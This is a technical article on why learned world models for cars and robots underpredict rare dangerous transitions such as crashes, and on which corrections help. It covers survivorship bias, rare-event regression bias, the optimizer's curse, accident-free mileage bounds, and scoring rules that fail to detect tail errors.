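# Why learned dynamics models underpredict rare dangerous transitions, and what corrects it

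## Learned dynamics models and what it means to underpredict danger

A learned dynamics model, also called a world model, is a statistical model, now usually a neural network, that learns from recorded data to predict the next state of an environment. Most such models take an action as part of their input. For example, given the view from a car's front camera and a planned path, a model can generate the next few seconds of video along that path. Engineers use these forecasts to choose actions for cars and robots, to train control software, and to test that software before it controls a real machine. The models are weak at predicting rare dangerous transitions, which are steps from an ordinary or tense state into a harmful one, such as from a near miss into a collision. Recordings contain few of these transitions, so a model can predict a safe outcome when a crash is coming.

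### From one prediction to a rollout

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, define the model as a probability distribution, which in compact notation is:

$$P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state, $o'$ the next observation (such as a camera image), $r$ a reward that scores progress on the task, and $\theta$ the parameters that training adjusts. The model outputs a probability distribution over next states. For a car following a loaded truck, it should assign most of the probability to the truck driving on, some to the truck braking, and a very small share to the truck shedding its load, and safety depends on that small share. A weather model has the same structure but no action.

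Two kinds of uncertainty widen that spread. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as whether the truck will brake, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A model trained on very few shed loads estimates their frequency poorly, and more data would improve that estimate.

The true state is usually hidden. A car has camera images but no list of every object on the street, so the model compresses past observations and actions into an internal state and predicts from that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be interchangeable for predicting reward and still differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, compression can drop a pedestrian who stepped behind a parked van two seconds ago while barely lowering the model's average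 score.

In a rollout, the software starts from the current state $s_0$ and an action $a_0$, draws $s_1$ from the distribution, picks the next action $a_1$, feeds both back into the model to draw $s_2$, and repeats this until it reaches a chosen horizon. Each rollout gives one predicted future, so running many gives a sample of futures. Every state after $s_0$ is the model's own output, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next, and the problem gets worse once the rollout leaves the situations that the training data covered. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) add a little noise to the past frames that their model reads, which makes it less sensitive to small errors in its own output.

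Small probabilities also add up along a rollout. If the true chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000 at each step, the chance of a crash within 100 steps is 9.5%. A model that predicts 1 in 10,000 per step gives a 1.0% chance over the same 100 steps, yet its error at each step is only 0.09 percentage points, which would hardly show in an average score.

### What a falsely safe forecast does in use

Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of these models: planning, training a policy on imagined experience, and evaluating a system without running it.

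In planning, software uses a dynamics model to predict the outcomes of several candidate actions, scores the predictions and carries out the action with the best score. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned from recordings of a table-top robot arm that people controlled remotely, and was then used to plan actions in new environments. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) scores driving plans by multiplying a weighted average of safety margin, progress and comfort by a safety factor that drops when the predicted video contains a collision. If the video omits a collision that would happen, the factor doesn't drop. A reckless path then looks as safe as a cautious one, and may score higher because it makes more progress.

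Considering more candidate actions can make this worse, because choosing the best predicted outcome favours actions the model overrates. Suppose a model misses the danger in 1 harmful action out of 20, independently each time. Among 20 harmful candidates, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks safe, and the planner will tend to pick that one. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) warn that scoring more candidates can improve a plan but also makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Predictions can be over-optimistic even when the video looks realistic. In one of their examples, a sharp, convincing video shows a robot arm reaching its target, but the action fails in reality. A corrected model produced a blurred and ghosted video that led to the best action available.

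Training on imagined experience means using the model's rollouts to train a policy, the rule that maps states to actions. Hafner and colleagues trained a policy this way to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They used a fixed set of recordings, and the policy never interacted with the game during training. This approach is attractive for robotics because a partly trained robot is often unsafe to operate. But the policy also learns the model's errors and keeps them after deployment, even if the model is no longer in use.

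*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) remains the clearest demonstration. Ha and Schmidhuber built a model of a level in the game Doom where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained policies entirely inside the model at different settings of its "temperature", which controls how random its sampled predictions are. At a temperature of 0.1, the predicted monsters never fired, and the resulting policy survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. At 1.15, the predicted monsters did fire, and their fireballs moved more erratically than real ones. The policy trained at that setting scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. At 1.30, the real score fell to 753 because the model had become too hard to learn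 from.

In evaluation, developers run a policy in the learned model instead of the real world and judge it by the results. Waymo (2026), the driverless-car company, uses a world model to simulate tornadoes, wrong-way vehicles and "what if" versions of recorded drives, for instance to check whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. A falsely safe model would too often indicate that it could. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, calls the required property outcome preservation, meaning that the rollout should end in the same success or failure as the real run. If a rollout succeeds where the robot would have failed, the policy looks better than it is. This inflation can be uneven. *DreamTrue* (2026) plots the success rates that baseline models predicted for robot policies against the reference rates, and fits the line $y =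 0.919x + 0.087$. On that line, a policy that always fails has a predicted success rate of 8.7%, while one that always succeeds has a predicted rate of about 100%, so the weakest policies are overrated the most.

Learned dynamics models can also be too pessimistic. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checked a video model against more than 1,600 real robot trials. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Such a model can help choose between two policies, but its predicted success rates can mislead about whether either is good enough to deploy.

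A learned model can also rank policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that if policies may change their behaviour over time without restriction, every imperfect model contains such a reversal, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does or all policies score the same. The proof establishes that reversals exist but provides little information about their size. Safety depends on how large they are and whether a planner's search will find them.

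### Three ways to underpredict

"Underpredicting danger" covers three separate errors, which a formula for expected harm keeps apart:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{s,a} N(s,a)\; q(s,a)\; m(s,a)$$

$N(s,a)$ is the expected number of times a rollout takes action $a$ in state $s$, $q(s,a)$ is the probability that the resulting transition is dangerous, and $m(s,a)$ is the average harm from such a dangerous transition. A model can underestimate any of the three.

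When $q$ is too low, the model gives the bad outcome too little probability from a dangerous state. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested this with dashcam footage from the last two seconds before real collisions. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, often generated futures without a crash. The paper attributes this to survivorship bias, since most of the dangerous situations in the data ended safely. Software around the model can cause the same error. Ha and Schmidhuber's model also predicted the probability that the player died in each frame, and their program counted a death only when that probability passed 50%. They found this steadier than sampling deaths from the predicted probability, because death is unlikely in any one frame. However, it also lets the player survive any number of frames in a rollout, even if each has a 30% predicted chance of death.

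When $m$ is too low, the model predicts the event but underestimates its severity. It might forecast a record storm as a strong one, or a serious crash as a minor one. Counting predicted events won't catch this error, because the model did predict a storm or a collision. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from cases where the designers left the hazard out of the scoring rule. Better prediction corrects the underestimated severity but not the missing hazard.

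When $N$ is too low, the model may correctly predict what follows a near miss, but its rollouts hardly ever produce one. In an extreme case, the Doom model at low temperature never generated a fireball, so its predictions of what happens when one hits were never used. Tests that start from recorded emergencies cannot reveal this error because they don't require the model to reach the dangerous state on its own.

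The three errors multiply. Suppose 1 drive in 100 contains a near miss, 1 near miss in 10 becomes a crash, and a crash causes 100 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.1 units per drive. A model that halves each factor predicts 0.0125, an eighth of the true figure.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Measuring these errors requires a few standard quantities. The base rate of an event is how often it occurs in the population of interest. Recall is the share of dangerous events that the model predicts. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it predicts danger. The table compares two invented models on the same 10,000 cases, of which 10 end in a crash, so the base rate is 0.1%.

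| | Model that never predicts a crash | Model that sometimes does |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes predicted | 0 | 8 |
| Crashes missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 100 |
| Safe cases predicted safe | 9,990 | 9,890 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 1.0% |

A model that never predicts a crash can be the most accurate one and still be useless as a warning. Meteorologists met this problem after John Finley, a US Army sergeant, began issuing tornado forecasts in 1884. He claimed that 95.6% to 98.6% of them were right. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching example from an Australian weather research centre, recounts a critic's reply that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, only 100 of Finley's 2,803 forecasts called for a tornado. In 1887 a general ordered the forecasts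 to stop because he believed a tornado prediction would do more harm than the tornado.

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate of crashes. The second model in the table raises 108 alarms, and 8 of them, about 7%, are real. On a test set of 5,000 crashes and 5,000 safe cases, with the same recall and false alarm rate, almost 99% of its alarms would be real. Researchers usually have to test on mixtures closer to this one, or they would have hardly any crashes to examine. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* used 100 accident scenes and 150 collision-free clips. Recall and false alarm rate can carry over from such a test to the road if the cases are similar, but the share of alarms that are real can't, because crashes are much rarer on the road.

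Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and these can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the cases to which a model gives a 10% chance of a crash, about 10% should end in one. A model that underpredicts danger gives probabilities that are too low. If its probabilities over the 10,000 cases add up to 2 expected crashes and 10 occur, it has understated the danger by a factor of five. However, a model that gives every case a 0.1% chance of a crash is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it assigns the same risk to an icy bend as to an empty car park. A model that is well calibrated across all cases can also be poorly calibrated on extreme outcomes, or on the particular plans that a planner selects.

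Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the problem. Statistical theory can show when scarce data push errors in one direction, but not how large those errors are in a given system. Controlled tests of driving and robot models compare forecasts with known outcomes, but only in cases the researchers picked. Weather records let researchers check forecasts against real extremes at the rate they naturally occur, but these forecasts don't take actions as input. Simulation studies of driverless cars can estimate crash probabilities too small to measure on the road, but any fault in the simulator affects the estimates. Tests of AI agents can show whether a simulated setting produces the same failures as real use, and how well a limited number of trials can predict rare harmful behaviour at scale.

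## Theory: how scarce danger becomes a one-sided error

Suppose a dangerous transition has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and a developer records 10,000 transitions of the relevant kind. The expected number of dangerous ones is 0.5, and the chance of recording none at all is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

If 100 developers each gathered a dataset of this size, about 61 of them would have no example of the event. The simplest estimate of its probability is the number of events divided by the number of transitions, which would be zero for those 61. About 30 developers would have one event and estimate 1 in 10,000, twice the true risk. The other 9 would have two or more events and overestimate by a factor of at least four. The 100 estimates would average 1 in 20,000, the true figure, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate.

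Rarity alone therefore makes estimates noisy and lopsided. Most are too low and a few are far too high, but they are not too low on average. The lopsidedness fades as the expected number of events grows. With 100,000 transitions and 5 expected events, 44% of datasets would understate the risk and 38% would overstate it. A systematic error must also come from how the data are gathered, how the model learns from them, or how a planner uses the result.

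### What an accident-free record can establish

A dataset with no events still limits how large the risk can plausibly be. If each of $n$ independent trials has event probability $p$, the chance of seeing no events is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

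If the true risk were higher than $3/n$, fewer than 5% of datasets of $n$ transitions would be free of events. After 10,000 event-free transitions, this bound is 3 in 10,000, which is six times the true risk in the example above. A model that learns a risk of zero from those transitions is therefore at the lowest end of a wide range of risks consistent with the data.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the US research organisation RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars, using the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news account of their report, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the death rate gives the same figure.

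Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, RAND calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A count of $k$ independent events has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a 95% margin of 20% requires $1.96/\sqrt{k} = 0.2$, or about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

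Waymo's cars have now driven about the shorter of these distances. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the pace it gave in March 2026, over 4 million miles a week, the total passed 275 million in July. However, those miles included at least one death, a January 2025 collision listed by Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for lawyers and researchers, so the zero-death calculation no longer applies. With one death, the same test requires about 435 million miles.

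Comparing a fleet's deaths per mile directly with the human benchmark makes the fleet look worse than it is, because the benchmark counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while the fleet's record includes every fatal crash that one of its cars was part of. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026 in which, according to police, another car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

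Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. Crashes with a serious injury or death are more common, and its cars had 95% fewer of them than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 3 such crashes, where the human rate would give 58, a difference much too large to be chance. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles by the American road safety institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes. It also found that the cars' crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample there was small.

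All these calculations assume that the risk per mile is constant and that miles are independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing environments can break both assumptions. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), makes the same objection to Waymo's record, that today's cars and software may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo pools mileage across software releases because each release alone would have too few miles for a firm conclusion.

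A bound also covers only the conditions in which the miles were driven. Waymo's comparison is limited to surface streets in cities with no appreciable snowfall. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, though nobody was hurt. The 271 million miles on surface streets provide very little information about how often a car will misread a closed freeway lane. Similarly, a million transitions recorded in dry weather do not bound a learned dynamics model's error on ice.

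### Too few events to learn the warning signs

A useful dynamics model has to predict which situations are dangerous as well as how common danger is overall. Logistic regression is one of the simplest ways to do this. It turns a warning sign $x$, such as the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead, into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{event}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}$$

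The intercept $\beta_0$ sets the general level of risk, and the slope $\beta_1$ sets how fast the risk rises with $x$. The standard way to fit them is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded data most probable.

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) argues that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. One of the paper's datasets had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, with only 1,042 at war. The same explanation applies to driving. Suppose a dataset has thousands of safe encounters and 5 crashes, and crashes mostly happen at high closing speeds. The slowest of those 5 crashes was probably faster than the slowest crash that could happen, because a small sample rarely includes the extreme case. Fast encounters that ended safely, however, are well represented. The model therefore tends to set the line between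 safe and dangerous speeds too high.

For a simple case with the slope fixed at 1, they derived an approximate formula for the average error in the intercept, where $\bar\pi$ is the average event probability:

$$E(\hat\beta_0-\beta_0)\approx\frac{\bar\pi-0.5}{n\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}\approx-\frac{1}{2n\bar\pi}$$

The last step holds when events are rare. The error is roughly $-1/(2n\bar\pi)$, where $n\bar\pi$ is the expected number of events. With 5 events, the intercept is about 0.1 too low, which lowers the estimated odds of a crash by about 10%. With 50 events, the estimated odds are about 1% too low. Allison (2012) concluded that the number of events matters more than their rarity. By that account, a 2% event rate is a problem with 20 events in 1,000 cases but not with 2,000 events in 100,000 cases.

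This bias is weaker evidence for underprediction than it appears. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) notes that maximum likelihood makes the predicted probabilities average out to the observed event rate, so the model does not understate the total number of crashes in the training data. If the model has only an intercept and no warning signs, its estimate is the observed frequency, which is unbiased. The intercept is still too low on average, but the curve that converts it into a probability cancels the error. When the model includes a warning sign, the low intercept usually comes with a slope that is too steep, as King and Zeng found in their simulations. The model then tends to underrate danger in ordinary-looking situations and overrate it in the most alarming ones.

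King and Zeng identified another problem, which is that the usual calculation treats the estimated coefficients as if they were exact. They recommend averaging the probability over the plausible values of the coefficients, which adds approximately

$$C=(0.5-\tilde\pi)\,\tilde\pi\,(1-\tilde\pi)\,V$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the estimated probability and $V$ is the variance of the estimated log-odds. For a 1% risk and a variance of 0.2, about what 5 events would give, the estimate rises to 1.1%. The change can be larger. In simulated datasets of 20,000 cases, 0.15% of them events, their full method differed from the standard one by up to 1.8 percentage points. That figure is the gap between two methods, though, and not an error measured against the truth. Their preferred estimates are themselves too high on average, a cost they accept because the estimates vary less. They expected bigger effects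 in neural networks, which have many more parameters, but their formulas do not cover them.

### Averaging over possible futures

Some models predict a single future and train by minimising squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. For a forecast $m$ of an uncertain quantity $Y$, the expected squared error is

$$E[(Y-m)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(m-E[Y])^2$$

The forecast affects only the last term, which is smallest when $m$ equals the average of the possible outcomes. That average may not be a possible outcome.

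Suppose a car is following a truck, and two seconds from now the gap between them will be 20 metres with probability 0.98, or 0 metres, a crash, with probability 0.02. The average is 19.6 metres. Forecasting 19.6 gives an expected squared error of 7.84, compared with 8.0 for forecasting 20 and 392 for forecasting a crash. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours a forecast only 40 centimetres below the normal gap, and software that checks this forecast for collisions will classify it as safe. If the software raises an alarm only when the predicted gap is under 1 metre, the true probability of a crash must exceed 95% to trigger it.

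The training has worked correctly here, and the model outputs the best possible single number. Predicting a single number loses the information about the crash, which a model can keep by outputting probabilities for both futures.

Training with squared error does not always cause this problem. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* describes a video generator trained to recover clips from noisy copies by minimising squared error. Such a generator starts each prediction from fresh noise, so it can produce different futures from the same starting point instead of one average future. A perfect one would show the truck crash in 2% of its samples, so a planner that drew only one sample per plan would still miss the crash 98% of the time. With 50 samples per plan, the chance that at least one showed the crash would be 64%.

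### Records that keep the safe endings

So far the records have been a fair sample of what happens. Suppose instead that 1,000 dangerous encounters take place and 100 end in a crash, a risk of 10%. The dataset keeps all 900 safe endings but only 5 of the crashes. A model that learns the frequency in the data will put the risk at 5 in 905, or 0.6%. In general, if the true risk is $p$ and the data keep a share $k_c$ of crashes and $k_s$ of safe endings, the learned risk is

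$$\frac{p\,k_c}{p\,k_c+(1-p)\,k_s}$$

This is survivorship bias, and unlike the noise from rarity it pushes nearly every dataset in the same direction.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* gives several reasons why driving data contain few crashes. Crashes are rare on public roads, staging many of them would be unacceptably dangerous, and the people who record the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The last reason differs from discarding crash records, because when a driver brakes in time, the safe ending accurately records what happens when a driver brakes. The problem arises when a planner uses the model to predict what would happen without braking.

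For example, suppose drivers brake in 990 of 1,000 encounters and avoid a crash every time. In the other 10 they don't brake, and 6 of them crash. The risk of crashing without braking is 60%, but that figure comes from only 10 cases. A model that makes little use of the planned action will estimate the risk at close to 0.6%, the crash rate across all encounters.

When crashes really are missing from the data, weighting can restore the true risk if the developer knows how many are missing. In the first example, the dataset kept 1 crash in 20, so counting each remaining crash 20 times gives 100 crashes and 900 safe endings, which restores the 10% risk. King and Zeng describe this kind of weighting for studies that deliberately collect all the rare events and only a fraction of the ordinary cases. Estimates of the true event rate can come from an outside source such as a census. Even with the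 weights, all the evidence about how crashes unfold still comes from 5 examples.

Adding crashes from another source can introduce a different bias. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease, because the patients also differ in their willingness to seek care. Accident videos and routine driving logs can similarly differ in camera quality or location, so a model could learn to predict crashes from the look of the footage. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* checks for this by including 50 collision-free clips from the same collection as its accident videos. A model that had learned only the look of the footage would predict crashes in those clips too.

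### Choosing the plan that looks safest

Even a model whose errors average out to zero can produce falsely safe forecasts once a planner chooses between them. Suppose a planner considers 100 plans, each with a true crash risk of 5%. The model's estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of 100 such errors is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the plan that looks safest has an apparent risk of

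$$5\%-2.5\times1.5\%\approx1.2\%$$

The chosen plan's true risk is still 5%. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. With 10 plans, the safest-looking one would have a predicted risk of about 2.7%, and with 1,000, about 0.1%, so a more thorough search makes the forecast underestimate the chosen plan's risk by more.

Searching is still worthwhile when the plans' true risks differ. If those risks vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the chosen plan will have an estimated risk of 0.8% and an average true risk of 4.2%. That is safer than a plan picked at random, but about five times as dangerous as forecast. The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average for all the plans, and moves it further when the estimates are noisier. In this example it would raise the chosen plan's estimate from 0.8% to 4.2%. The correction requires a good estimate of how large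 the model's errors are, which is hardest to get for unusual actions. Planners can also penalise plans on which several models disagree.

The effect is weaker if the model makes the same mistake about every plan, because the planner then has fewer favorable errors to choose from. A shared mistake is still a problem if it makes all the plans look safe. Wang and colleagues observe that the planner's search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most, so good average accuracy is not enough.

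### Small risks over many steps

If the risk of a crash at each step is $h$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one crash in $T$ steps is $1-(1-h)^T$. A per-step risk of 0.001 therefore gives a 9.5% chance over 100 steps, as in the earlier rollout example. A model that puts the per-step risk at 0.0002 gives 2.0%. The absolute error is larger over 100 steps than over one, but the relative error is similar, since both the per-step risk and the total are too low by a factor of about five.

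Accumulating risk over many steps can also bias the total low, even when the per-step estimates are right on average. The formula flattens out as $h$ rises, because a drive with several crashes counts only once. Overestimates of $h$ therefore raise the total by less than equally large underestimates lower it. Suppose the true per-step risk is 0.001, and half of all training datasets lead to an estimate of 0 while the other half lead to 0.002. Over 1,000 steps, the true chance of a crash is 63%, but the two kinds of model predict 0% and 86%, an average of 43%. Over 100 steps, the average prediction is too low by less than half a percentage point, so this effect matters mainly for long rollouts.

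### What more data would fix

More data of the same kind shrinks random errors but does not affect errors that come from training the model to predict an average or from leaving out crashes. The table shows how the errors in the examples above would change with 100 times as much data, assuming random errors become ten times smaller.

| Source of error | True value | Original data | 100 times as much |
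|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with few events | Correct odds | Odds 10% too low (5 events) | Odds 0.1% too low (500 events) |
| Squared-error forecast of the gap | 20 m or a crash | 19.6 m | 19.6 m |
| Dataset missing 95% of crashes | 10% risk | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Safest-looking of 100 equal plans | 5% risk | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Uncertain per-step risk over 1,000 steps | 63% risk | 43% on average | 63% on average |

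In the survivorship example, extra data gives a developer more reason to trust the wrong estimate of risk. With 5 crashes in 905 encounters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%. With 500 crashes in 90,500 encounters, it narrows to between 0.5% and 0.6%. Both intervals are far below the true risk of 10%.

New data help the planner evaluate unusual plans only if the data include unusual actions. Another million hours of careful human driving may barely reduce the model's errors about swerving or late braking, even as its average score continues to improve.

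### When the error runs the other way

Some corrections for rare events overestimate their probability. Firth's method, a widely used remedy for small-sample bias in logistic regression, works in the simplest case as if the data contained an extra half event and an extra half non-event. With 10,000 transitions and a true risk of 1 in 20,000, the average estimate becomes 1 in 10,000, twice the true risk. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* describes this overestimation and proposes two modifications that make the average prediction equal the observed event rate.

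Training on extra crashes can have a similar effect. If crashes make up half of the training cases but only 0.1% of real ones, a logistic model will greatly overstate the risk until someone adjusts it. King and Zeng give the adjustment, in which $\tau$ is the real share of events and $\bar y$ is their share in the training data:

$$\hat\beta_0-\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right)\right]$$

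Here the correction subtracts 6.9 from the intercept, which lowers an unadjusted risk estimate of 50% to 0.1% and one of 99% to 9%. A video generator has no single intercept to lower in this way. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, about half of the training samples came from a collection of accident videos, so the tests on collision-free driving are essential for checking whether the model now predicts too many accidents.

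The formula for accumulated risk can also overstate danger, because it assumes every drive is equally risky. Suppose 1 drive in 10 has a per-step crash risk of 0.01 and the rest have none. The average per-step risk is 0.001, which gives a 9.5% chance of a crash over 100 steps. The true chance is 6.3%, because the risk is concentrated in a few drives, and repeat crashes in the same drive don't increase the share of drives that crash.

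Long rollouts can also produce collisions that would never happen, even if the model's errors are unbiased. Suppose a car is driving steadily with a crash barrier 1 metre away, on one side only. At each step the model adds a random sideways error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, equally likely to be in either direction. After 100 steps, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, and the chance that the predicted car has hit the barrier by then is about 4%. After 400 steps, the chance is about 30%.

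Because real crashes are rare, random drift like this creates many more false crashes than it hides real ones. If 1 drive in 1,000 would hit the barrier, and drift reverses the predicted outcome in 4% of cases of either kind, then over 1,000 drives the model will predict about 40 crashes that don't happen and will have only a 4% chance of missing the real one. If its training data also left out most crashes, the same model can predict a collision with a barrier on an easy road and a clear path where a truck is about to brake. These errors can offset each other, so the total number of predicted crashes can look right even when the individual forecasts are wrong.

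## Theory: why average scores do not reveal errors about extremes

Developers usually train and compare forecasting models by their average score over many cases. With a well-designed score, forecasting the true probabilities gives the best average in the long run. But a model can come very close to that average while badly understating the chance or severity of a rare disaster.

### Proper scoring rules

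Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe a tournament in which a forecaster states a probability distribution and then pays a penalty that depends on the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution is $Q$ can never expect a lower penalty by stating some other distribution $P$:

$$E_{Y\sim Q}[S(Q,Y)]\le E_{Y\sim Q}[S(P,Y)]$$

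It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. For yes-or-no events, the simplest example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. For numerical outcomes such as wind speed, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

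$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and the second term is 1 if the outcome is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold $x$. All three scores are strictly proper and can also be used for training. Minimising the average log score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation.

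### How little a rare event adds

Suppose the true chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000 and a model puts it at 1 in 10,000. Forecasting the true probability gives an expected Brier score of 0.000999, and the model's is worse by only 0.0000008, or 0.08%. The log score is more sensitive. The model's expected log score is 18% worse, and a model that gave a crash zero probability would get an infinite penalty the first time one happened. But neither score can reveal the error until a crash occurs. A test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no crashes, and the model that understates the risk would then score better than the true probability under both rules.

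A dynamics model also predicts ordinary outcomes, and errors about those can make up most of the score. Suppose again that a car is following a truck, with a 2% chance of a crash (a gap of 0 metres). Otherwise, the gap averages 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The table shows the expected CRPS of three forecasts.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS (metres) |
|---|---|
| The true distribution | 0.934 |
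| No chance of a crash, ordinary gap correct | 0.942 |
| Correct chance of a crash, ordinary gap 20 cm too large | 0.945 |

The forecast that leaves out the crash scores better than the one that includes it. A proper score guarantees only that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution, so it may not favor the safer of two wrong forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data.

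### The impossibility result

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that choosing a better proper score does not fully solve the problem. One distribution has a heavier tail than another if its chance of exceeding a threshold, divided by the other's, keeps growing as the threshold rises. Suppose $F$ has a heavier tail than the true distribution. For any proper score and any margin, however small, some forecast with a tail as heavy as $F$'s has an expected score within that margin of the best possible.

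To construct it, they mix a small share $\lambda$ of $F$ into $G$, giving $F_\lambda=(1-\lambda)G+\lambda F$. Far enough out, the heavy part dominates however small $\lambda$ is. Writing $\bar S(P,Q)$ for the expected score of forecast $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$, they show that

$$\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left[\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\right]$$

The bracket does not depend on $\lambda$, so the difference in expected scores shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ does. Yet however close the forecast gets to the truth, its type of tail differs from the true one for any $\lambda$ above zero.

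The forecast in this proof has too heavy a tail, but a tail that is too light can be just as hard to detect. Suppose that in 999 storms out of 1,000, damage follows an exponential distribution with a mean of \$1 million. In the remaining storm, damage exceeds \$$x$ million with probability $1/(1+x)^2$. A forecast that uses only the exponential part understates the chance of damage above \$20 million by a factor of about 1,100, but its expected CRPS is worse by only about 1 part in 20 million.

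Despite the theorem, a strictly proper score can detect any particular error given enough data, and can assess the predicted probability of a fixed event, such as a crash in the next two seconds. Brehmer and Strokorb add that high quantiles, and the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, are easier to assess than the tail itself. The theorem therefore matters more for estimating how bad the worst storm could be than for predicting whether a car will crash, where the main obstacle is the lack of crash data.

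Using several scores together doesn't avoid the result, according to Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid it by keeping only the largest observations, dividing each by a threshold that rises as the dataset grows, and scoring forecasts of those ratios. Their theory covers tails that follow a power law, and the user has to choose how many observations count as extreme.

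### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring models only on cases where the disaster happened favors models that overpredict disasters. Suppose 10 of 1,000 encounters end in a crash, all of them among 100 tense encounters. A calibrated model gives a 10% chance of a crash in each tense encounter and 0% in the rest. A model that gives 90% for every encounter is far less accurate overall, but it scores better on the 10 crashes.

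| Cases graded | Honest model's Brier score | Alarmist model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 crashes | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| All 1,000 encounters | 0.009 | 0.802 |

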